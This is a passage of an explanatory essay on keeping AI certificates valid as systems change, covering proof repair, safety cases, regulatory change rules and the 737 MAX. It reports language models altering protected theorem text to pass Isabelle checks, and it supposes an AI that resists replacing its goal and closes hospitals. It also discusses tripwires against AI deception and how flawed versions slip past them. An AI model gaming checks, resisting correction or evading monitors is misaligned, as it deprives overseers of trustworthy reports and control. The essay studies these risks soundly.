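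The earlier task's data is also only a sample. With N examples, and a permitted chance β that the certificate is wrong, the worst-case error on the sample has to stay below

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 examples and a β of 1%, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which is acceptable for a hate-speech filter. For the grid controller's limit of one failure in a million, the formula requires more than two trillion examples. A sharper formula for rare events would still require about 4.6 million, and no weights in the box could fail on any of them.

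The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, so it doesn't help when the grid changes. It also depends on who runs the update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune its model while guaranteeing that the model keeps its original behaviour. This could work if the company runs the fine-tuning itself, but customers who have the weights can skip the projection.

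### Keeping software proofs current

The monitor, the backup controller and the program that passes commands to the batteries are ordinary software, and engineers can prove facts about their code. seL4, the verified operating-system kernel from the DARPA project, has proofs of this kind, written in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. According to *PROMISE* (2026), which describes an AI prover, the seL4 project emphasises that it maintains these proofs continuously as the kernel changes.

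The work of re-verifying a kernel after a change depends on how many other parts of the kernel the change affects. The team that verified seL4 reported in 2009 that a new system call, which only combined existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week of one person's work to verify. Another change altered less than 5% of the code, but it affected facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Re-verifying the kernel took about a year of one person's work, or 17% of the original proof effort.

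Work of this kind looks like a good task for AI, because Isabelle rejects any proof with a mistake in it. In early 2026 researchers published several studies of language models on seL4, including *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). *PROMISE* tests models on 223 of the kernel's theorems and counts a theorem as solved only if Isabelle accepts the whole file that contains it. The test probably understates what AI can do now, because the models in it, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. But it may also overstate AI's ability, because seL4's proofs are public and a model may have seen them during training. Finding a proof for a finished theorem is also easier than maintenance, where a change to the kernel may require changing the theorems themselves.

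Slow proof checking is another obstacle. In one part of the seL4 proof, Isabelle takes more than a minute to process a single step, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). An AI that tried a thousand such steps one after another would need about 17 hours.

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, gave language models twelve failed Isabelle proofs from four projects to repair. They tried five procedures three times on each proof, and 138 of the 180 runs produced a valid repair. The procedure that allowed a single attempt without feedback succeeded in 22 of its 36 runs, while the best procedure, which let the model try again, succeeded in 32.

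Their other finding matters more for certificates. Isabelle accepted 144 of the final proposals, but in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. Isabelle can't detect this, because it checks whether a theorem follows, not whether it is still the theorem the engineers wanted. For example, someone could "repair" the thermostat's proof by raising the limit from 22 degrees to 25. Woodcock and colleagues therefore use a separate program to check that the model changed only what it was allowed to. When they let the model edit only the body of the proof, it made no such changes and still repaired 29 of 36 proofs.

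So AI can do some of the repair work, and a simple check stops it from changing the claim. But twelve proofs are too few to show how much of the year spent on that one seL4 change AI would have saved.

### Updating a safety case in parts

No single proof covers the whole grid controller. The operator has a theorem about the frequency, statistics about the forecasts, test reports for the batteries, and a judgement that the model of the grid is good enough. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that in aviation or nuclear power such a case remains largely valid until the design changes. But the owner of an AI application often depends on another company's language model, which that company may update without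 notice. The owner then can't keep the system as the safety case describes it.

Few operators could keep up if every update meant arguing the whole safety case again. Zheng and colleagues propose dividing the system into components with contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Suppose the network that forecasts demand must be accurate to within 100 megawatts each hour, as long as its sensors work. The theorem about the frequency then relies only on this guarantee. If the engineers replace the network, they only need to show that the new one meets the same contract, and the theorem still holds.

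An operator can certify the controller as a whole without defining a good forecast, but then any change to the forecasting network puts the whole certificate in doubt. Contracts take more work at the start and less at each later update, but they help only while the boundaries between components stay the same. If the new network forecasts demand by region instead of for the whole country, the engineers may have to justify again every claim that used the national figure.

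In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site. One part of its software plans the route. A separate safety module slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, to show that the safety module, which has only 209 states, can never get stuck. This result depends only on the safety module, so it would still hold if the route planner were replaced. The probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone depends on how often the planner makes mistakes, so the engineers would have to recalculate it.

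They have built a tool that reruns such probability calculations whenever someone changes the properties to be checked, then rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. For updates after deployment, they propose tracing each claim to the models it depends on and sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would also estimate the resources needed to gather new evidence for each claim. Software would repeat the checks that need few resources, and people would handle those that need many or are dangerous.

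The uncertain claims may be the main difficulty. A survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues found that people still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, lists some of the evidence that different changes to a system can invalidate. The examples in the last column apply this list to the grid.

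| What changes | Evidence it can invalidate | Example on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The part that condenses sensor readings | Whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy | How sure it is about the load on a line |
| The part that predicts what happens next | Safety margins and filters based on the predictions | How much charge to hold in reserve |
| The measure of what is costly or dangerous | The ranking of possible plans | Which power station to call on first |
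| Sensors or software | Limits on reaction time | Whether the backup can take over in time |

Researchers have barely tested these methods on systems that keep changing. Wang and colleagues, who cite 163 works, write that direct evidence for automatic recertification of continuously updated systems of this kind "remains sparse". They also warn that successfully adapting to new conditions doesn't show that a system is still safe. The proposals from Zheng and colleagues are a research agenda. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of their framework that works before deployment, and engineers still have to add many of its links by hand.

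In the meantime, Wang and colleagues recommend releasing updates in stages. Engineers first test the new version on a fixed set of normal and difficult scenarios, then run it beside the old version, or in a small part of the system, without giving it full control. If the signs are bad, they stop the learning, go back to the earlier version, restrict where the system may operate, or ask people to review it. Wang and colleagues say this isn't a universal certificate. It requires engineers to keep the old version ready to restore.

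## Which changes require a new certificate

Rechecking a changed system takes time and money even when a verifier can reuse its earlier work, so operators need a rule for when to do it. Any change to S, F or M requires a new mathematical certificate. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and AI have written looser rules, since few manufacturers could repeat a full approval for every small correction.

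Their approvals rest mostly on test results, engineering analyses and documents, and rarely on proofs. Aviation comes closest to relying on proofs, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts formal proofs in place of some software tests, but nobody proves that a whole aircraft is safe. The rules below therefore specify when tests and paperwork must be repeated.

### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

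In the United States, most makers of medical devices that use AI need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. A maker generally has to apply again if it changes the intended use, or if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from new data, this could mean an application for almost every retrained version.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with the device. A later change that follows the plan needs no new application. The FDA's advice on writing such plans is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

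- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device gets the same update.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks that the maker fixes beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

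The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. One of its hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real emergencies it detects within a set margin of the original device's. If the new version passes the planned tests, the maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version.

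If the retrained model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker needs a new application to add this to the device's approved uses, because the plan contained no tests of predictions. A maker that retrains software for recommending ventilator settings also needs a new application if it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, even though the retraining itself was on the list of planned changes.

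The FDA generally treats a device as adulterated and misbranded if its maker departs from the plan, and can then have the device seized. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too, since a maker could otherwise avoid the limits by rewriting them.

In the intensive-care example, the maker compares each version with the original device. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate to 85% without any of them failing the comparison. When each version is compared with the original, no version could pass with a rate below 93%. The same concern applies when a company seeks approval on the ground that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the device on sale has a change control plan, the law requires a comparison with the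 version from before the planned changes.

Such a plan sets limits in advance, like the box of permitted weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate. The box comes with a proof, whereas the FDA approves a procedure and relies on the maker to follow it. The maker has to test each new version, and the reliability of those tests depends on the data the maker collects.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

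The EU's AI Act uses a similar trigger for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the act's list, providers do the assessment themselves.

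Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a **substantial modification**, which Article 3(23) defines as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Recital 128, in the act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

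Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. If the grid controller were in the EU, nightly retraining within written limits could qualify. But a provider that assesses its own system doesn't have to convince a regulator that the limits are sensible, as a maker with an FDA plan does.

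The controller might not count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, narrows what counts as a safety component. A system has a safety function if the intended purpose set by its provider is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not. A company that sells its controller as a way to cut balancing costs could try to argue that the duties don't apply.

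The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Most would have started in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the duties start come under them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives owners a reason to avoid significant changes to an old system, even ones that would make it safer.

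#### Changes that are hard to classify

In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial. Schnurr (2026) works through some borderline cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

A shop chain buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If its personnel department starts using the system to decide on promotions, adds data from performance reviews and has it analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the department only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides, because different people now get interviews although no code or training data has changed. The case is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and may depend on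 whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement.

Providers can therefore choose how broadly to write the initial assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but exempts more later changes. This also gives providers an incentive to describe future changes as vaguely as they can, which is presumably why the FDA insists on specific descriptions.

Schnurr's hospital example shows a problem that even a careful plan can miss. Four AI systems from different companies share information. The first estimates how risky an operation is for a patient. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. Following its plan, the first system's maker retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a given risk score now means something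 slightly different, so the ward alarm may work worse even though it hasn't been changed. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, so nobody has to assess the four together again.

### How a changed aircraft design gets approval

Aviation regulators have used triggers of this kind for much longer. An aircraft design needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval that the design meets safety rules. A manufacturer that revises the design can ask to amend the old certificate instead of applying for a new one. Part 21 of the FAA's regulations sorts changes as follows.

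1. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve it under a method that the FAA has accepted. All other changes are major and need the FAA's approval.
2. If a change is so extensive that someone would have to re-examine practically the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.
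3. For any other major change, the manufacturer amends the existing certificate. In principle the changed aircraft must meet the current safety rules. Older rules can still apply if the change isn't "significant", to areas that the change doesn't affect, and where meeting the current rules would add little safety or be impractical.

A change counts as significant if, among other things, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Amending a certificate saves a lot of work and keeps parts with a long safety record in use. It also lets a new aircraft partly follow rules that are decades old. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The agency accepted Boeing's argument that bringing the cockpit's warning system fully up to the current standard would be impractical.

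### The 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was high, the engines tended to push it higher still, so the controls felt too light to meet the certification rules. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

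In the original design, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly close to a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now set off MCAS in ordinary flight, shortly after take-off. If the pilots corrected the tail, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

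#### The assessments that Boeing did not redo

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". MCAS could therefore rely on a single sensor, which would not have been acceptable under a "catastrophic" rating because no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds.

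The larger MCAS kept this rating. In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board noted that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In flight, that fault also makes the control column shake and sets off speed and altitude warnings, so pilots have to deal with several alarms at once.

The FAA told reporters in 2019 that the change to MCAS had not triggered an additional safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. The tail has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect, so letting MCAS move it further at those speeds seemed harmless. This reasoning accounts for how hard MCAS could push, but not for how much more often a fault could now activate it, or how close to the ground.

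Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

#### What the investigations concluded

Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions followed the industry's guidelines but were wrong. They also blamed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its omission from the pilots' manuals, and maintenance mistakes.

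The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions, examined the certification. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function, because different groups received the information in fragments. It also found that checking each altered part against the rules does not adequately cover how changes add up and interact, or the demands they make on pilots. The panel recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

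The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in old designs. The same office had reported earlier that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

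A committee of the US House of Representatives put more weight on misconduct. Its 2020 report describes minutes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the low-speed version of MCAS.

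These findings are compatible. The process let Boeing treat a fourfold increase as a detail of a function it had already assessed, and Boeing had commercial reasons to do so. An honest manufacturer could have made the same mistake, and a stricter rule might also have failed if the people applying it had hidden the change.

With a mathematical certificate, the 0.6-degree limit would have been part of S, so the theorem would no longer have applied once the limit changed to 2.5 degrees, however small the engineers thought the change was. But the pilots' reaction time would have been part of M, and a new proof could have succeeded with the same wrong assumption about it.

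### Audits by the calendar

Illinois will require audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone notices a change. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, must have an independent party audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large developer at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

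A company that qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also has rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a review of the company's compliance programme, so passing it doesn't certify any particular model. A developer could pass by following its own published safety framework, even if the framework's requirements are too weak.

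The act also requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But developers write this report themselves and nobody has to approve it before the release, so an independent check may come many months later.

### What each trigger misses

| When people must check again | Where the rule applies | What it can miss | Burden |
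| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every change | Mathematical certificates, automated release checks | Changes in the surroundings | Grows with the number of updates |
| After a substantial change | AI Act, FDA, FAA | Small changes that add up, effects on connected systems, changes that the maker misjudges or hides | Moderate, but includes deciding what counts |
| At fixed intervals | Illinois SB 315 | Anything that happens between two checks | Predictable, but the same if nothing has changed |

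Checking after every change would have caught the new version of MCAS. This is practical only if each check takes little time and effort, and software companies already run many automatic checks before each release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit AI systems in use. In some of the designs, engineers translate legal and safety requirements into rules that a program can test, and the program blocks any update that fails. But many of the studies only propose a design or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one under realistic conditions. Automatic rules also work only for requirements that engineers can express as a test, and engineers face the same problem when they write F.

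When people do the checking, the obstacle is how often updates arrive. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, describe armed forces that buy vehicles and aircraft over decades, while the AI models on board need updates within days or even hours. The paper recommends incremental certification but gives 2027 to 2029 as the period for demonstrating it. An office that takes two weeks to approve an update will fall behind if one arrives every day, and engineers may then be tempted to hold back security fixes or combine many changes into one release that is harder to examine.

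A check that runs only when the system changes also misses changes in its environment. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy can fall because its incoming data has changed, while the usual signs of trouble, such as processor load, stay normal. New solar panels affect the grid controller this way, but they don't trigger a check because nobody files a change request for them.

A threshold for substantial changes keeps the number of checks manageable, but the maker usually makes the first judgment about whether a change exceeds it, and has to pay for a new assessment if it does. Comparing each version with the last one assessed, rather than the previous one, accounts for small changes that add up. Because an update may also affect how a system interacts with others, regulators could require makers to tell the owners of connected systems about updates so that they can run their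 own tests. Both measures depend on makers disclosing their changes.

Fixed intervals leave less room for argument about when a new certificate is due. They also catch slow changes in the surroundings, if the auditors test the system itself and don't only read documents. Their weakness is delay. A developer that releases an update every two weeks puts out 26 versions between yearly audits. If a fault appears on a random day, the average time until the next audit is six months, and the auditors may still miss it.

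The grid controller needs a new certificate for every version and every day, which is practical because software does most of the checking. If each renewal took a team of engineers and test pilots, the operator would have to accept certificates that last longer and a rule about which changes require a new one.

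## What happens when an error is found after deployment

Renewing the grid controller's certificate every day catches changes, but a certificate can be wrong when the operator issues it, and people may not find the mistake until the controller has run for weeks. The single proof for the laboratory's AI carries the same risk. The two plans differ most in what people can do after they find the mistake.

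### Four kinds of error

A certificate can have a mistake in its specification, world model or proof. It can also be out of date because the system or setting has changed.

| What is wrong | Example for the grid controller | Example for the laboratory's AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification | F limits the frequency but not how often one village loses power | The goal leaves out something people care about |
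| The world model | M leaves out solar panels that switch off during a disturbance | The engineers' description of the chip is wrong |
| The proof or its checker | The checker accepts an invalid proof | The checker approves a successor with a different goal |
| The system or setting has changed | A storm takes out a line at noon | The AI moves to hardware that the proof doesn't cover |

Only a mistake in the proof or its checker makes the theorem itself doubtful.

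### Where the bugs in verified software were

The 737 MAX is an example of a system that changed until its approval no longer covered it. The best evidence on the other kinds of error comes from people who searched for bugs in software that already had a proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to stay in agreement even if some crash. Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and users. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The team searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols.

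The shim-layer bugs are world-model errors, because the proofs relied on assumptions that the surrounding code didn't meet. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data, and a user could see a reply without the request it answered.

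IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If a bank used the altered server, a customer might pay the same bill twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't count it as a bug, then added a comment to the code to make the omission clear.

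The worst tool bug was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, this program could report that verification had succeeded, even for code that was plainly wrong. The prover in IronFleet's package did crash, because the package included the wrong version of some libraries. The parts of the verifier that reason about proofs worked correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three prototypes, and they examined the operating system and the core of the verifiers less closely. Still, the verified protocols did impressively well compared with unverified ones. In a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without such proofs, the team found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system.

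In a compiler study published in 2011, researchers fed randomly generated programs to eleven C compilers, found bugs in all of them and reported 325 in total. One of the eleven, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for much of its code. In six cases CompCert silently produced wrong machine code, and all six came from its unverified front end, which reads the source program. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, while every other compiler they tested had some in that part. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proofs to more of the front end.

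#### Recent cases

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Another AI ran the program on 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also crashed the program with a 156-byte file whose header listed its contents as several exabytes of data, because nobody had verified the code that reads headers.

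The specification can be wrong even when an AI has proved every claim. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote and verified security software, including an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs and the tests of the smallest version both succeeded. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

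The checker can fail as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security company got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version gave the whole text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text isn't empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

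The bug wasn't in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. Exploiting the bug requires an option that lets the results of compiled code count as proof. Lean lists that option among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader could have noticed it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days, but every stable release up to then had contained the bug.

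A second checker helps catch errors. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built two verified checkers for each proof format, so some errors that would have gone unnoticed appeared as disagreements between the checkers. Both checkers can still make the same error if they share a wrong specification. Reviewers also found a false proof that was accepted because two trusted components interpreted the same text differently.

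Most of these errors were in the assumptions, the specification, or the tools around the checker, where the proof couldn't have caught them. People found them by testing and reviewing finished software. Finding errors this way works for a certificate if the operator can act on the discovery.

### Repairing the grid controller's certificate

Suppose that M assumes rooftop solar panels keep running when the frequency dips, but one common type switches off below 49.7 hertz. A power station fails, the frequency drops below that level, and thousands of these panels stop supplying power. The frequency then falls faster than M allows.

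1. The monitor detects that the measurements have left the range M predicts.
2. Control passes to the backup controller, which calls on reserve plants to stop the fall.
3. The operator withdraws the certificate, so that nobody can use it as a reason to restart version 3.2.
4. The engineers find the cause and propose a patch that adds the panels to M, and other people review the patch.
5. The verifier checks version 3.2 against the new M. If this fails, the engineers retrain the controller and try again.
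6. The operator reopens every other certificate that relied on the old description of the panels.

The last step is easy to overlook. Each certificate has to name the exact version of M it relies on, or nobody will know which ones to reopen. Reopening them can also be expensive, because if twenty regional controllers rely on the same description, the operator may have to run all twenty regions on backup at once.

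An error in the checker plays out differently because it doesn't show in the grid's behavior. The controller may be working perfectly when the operator learns of a bug like the one in Lean. Every certificate the faulty checker accepted is then in doubt, although most of the claims are probably true. If the operator has kept the proofs, a corrected or different checker can recheck them, which is much quicker than finding new proofs.

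If the setting has changed, the monitor may raise an alarm, and if it doesn't, the certificate will still expire within a day. A specification error is harder to catch because the monitor compares the grid with M, not with what people want. A controller that keeps the frequency steady by repeatedly cutting off one village never triggers an alarm. Someone has to complain, and someone with authority over the specification F has to agree that F is wrong.

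Engineers can look for such gaps in advance by deliberately breaking a program to see whether verification then fails, as Fonseca and colleagues suggest. Their tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification by disabling pieces of code at random, which took an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another. For the grid, the engineers could build a controller that cuts off the same village every evening, and they would need to add a clause to F if the verifier approved it.

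Revising F also creates a temptation to weaken it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on software security, points out that when a proof fails, an organisation can either fix what the proof caught or weaken the specification until the proof passes. An organisation under pressure to release may see the weaker specification as engineering judgement. After the failure with the solar panels, for example, the operator could widen the permitted band to 49 hertz and have a valid certificate the same day. The article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

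#### What the repair needs

First, the error has to be detectable. An alarm can go off before the frequency leaves its band. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) attaches a measurable indicator to individual claims in a safety case. Its example is a simulated car that has to recognise traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the car's detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. While the car drives, confidence in the detector rises slowly as long as the share of missed cones stays below a threshold, and drops at once when it doesn't. The drop is deliberately larger than standard statistics would justify. An operator could monitor the accuracy of the demand forecast in the same way, and withdraw the certificate when confidence gets too low.

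Training tends to make errors in the world model matter more. Wang and colleagues note that a system that plans with a model can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If M overstates how quickly a battery can respond, a controller trained in M will learn to rely on that battery. That controller is therefore more likely to run into the error than one that ignored M.

The repair also needs a working fallback. If the engineers proved the backup controller safe with the same M, the solar panels might cause both controllers to fail on the same afternoon. The backup's proof should therefore use fewer and more cautious assumptions, for example that all the rooftop panels could switch off together.

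Finally, people have to stop the harm before it becomes irreversible. A grid can collapse in seconds, so the switch to the backup must be automatic. The patch to M can take weeks if the backup can cope for that long and the operator accepts the extra cost. If the operator could only wait for the patch, being able to withdraw the certificate would help little.

### A proven goal can be a proven mistake

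Suppose the laboratory gave its AI the goal of reducing hospital admissions, using admissions as a rough measure of health. The proof is correct, and the goal stays the same through every rewrite. In the second year, the AI discovers that people who live far from a hospital are admitted less often, and it starts closing hospitals.

The engineers want to replace the goal with a better one, but the AI has the same reason to refuse as Omohundro's chess robot. With the new goal, it would reopen hospitals and admissions would rise, which is a bad outcome under its current goal. The proof makes the problem worse, because it guarantees that every version will accept only changes that keep the old goal.

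The AI handles some other errors better than the grid's engineers do. If it is wrong about the world, its plans fail, which gives it a reason to correct its beliefs without waiting for anyone to patch a model. It also has a reason to repair a faulty proof checker, since a bad successor would serve its present goal poorly. But if a checker with a bug like IronFleet's approves even one successor with a different goal before the AI finds the fault, that successor will protect the new goal. An undetected flaw in new hardware could have the same result.

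The mistakes people most need to repair in a self-governing AI are mistakes about its goal, and the proof gives them no way to fix them. Proponents of the pre-launch plan saw this early and considered several remedies.

### The Last Judge and the built-in escape hatch

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Before the AI took its irrevocable step, the Last Judge would see a prediction of the outcome and answer only yes or no.

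The judge can answer only yes or no, so that the judge can stop the future but not design it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. His reason was that adjusting the outcome to one's own taste would amount to taking over the world. After a no, the programmers could try another design, but he would allow them only about three attempts and would consider them incompetent if they needed more.

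Limiting the number of attempts also lowers the chance of launching a bad design. Suppose that nine designs in ten are bad, and that the judge approves every good design and one in ten bad ones. The chance of launching a bad design is then 9% with a single attempt and 22% with up to three, because each new design is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

Yudkowsky also worried that the judge might reject a good outcome. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many of them, including abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A good future is likely to contain something that shocks people today. He didn't think he would get ten out of ten such judgements right himself, and he was unsure whether the finished theory would call for a judge at all.

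The judge's power ends at launch, however. Yudkowsky relied on the AI's goal to handle errors that appear later. An AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition would stop, or turn itself into something else, if it worked out that people would want that. He called this an escape hatch built into the design, not "tacked on". When people's wishes were too unclear to predict, he wanted a young AI to leave the question open, ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

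An AI with this goal would reopen the hospitals by itself once it understood that people wanted health rather than low admissions. This safeguard fails if the mistake is in the procedure for predicting people's wishes. Suppose the procedure gives too much weight to comfort. The AI then uses it to predict whether people would approve of a comfortable but empty life, and concludes that they would. The safeguard contains the error it has to catch, as does a backup controller that shares the main controller's faulty model.

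### Tripwires

In the 2013 comments on Sotala's post, Yudkowsky gave the example of tripwire code that halts the AI when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers, before it has found one. People would watch for other signs that nobody knows how to express in code, and he saw the Last Judge as a safeguard of this second type.

His rule is that the project should end if a tripwire is triggered. If the AI starts planning to deceive people, something in the basic approach has failed, and removing that one plan does not fix the cause.

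A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the tripwire catches a flawed version 80% of the time, and the developers' fixes never remove the underlying flaw. If they restart the AI after every alarm, the chance that a flawed version gets past the tripwire within five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. After enough rounds, they are almost sure to end up with a flawed AI that doesn't trigger the alarm.

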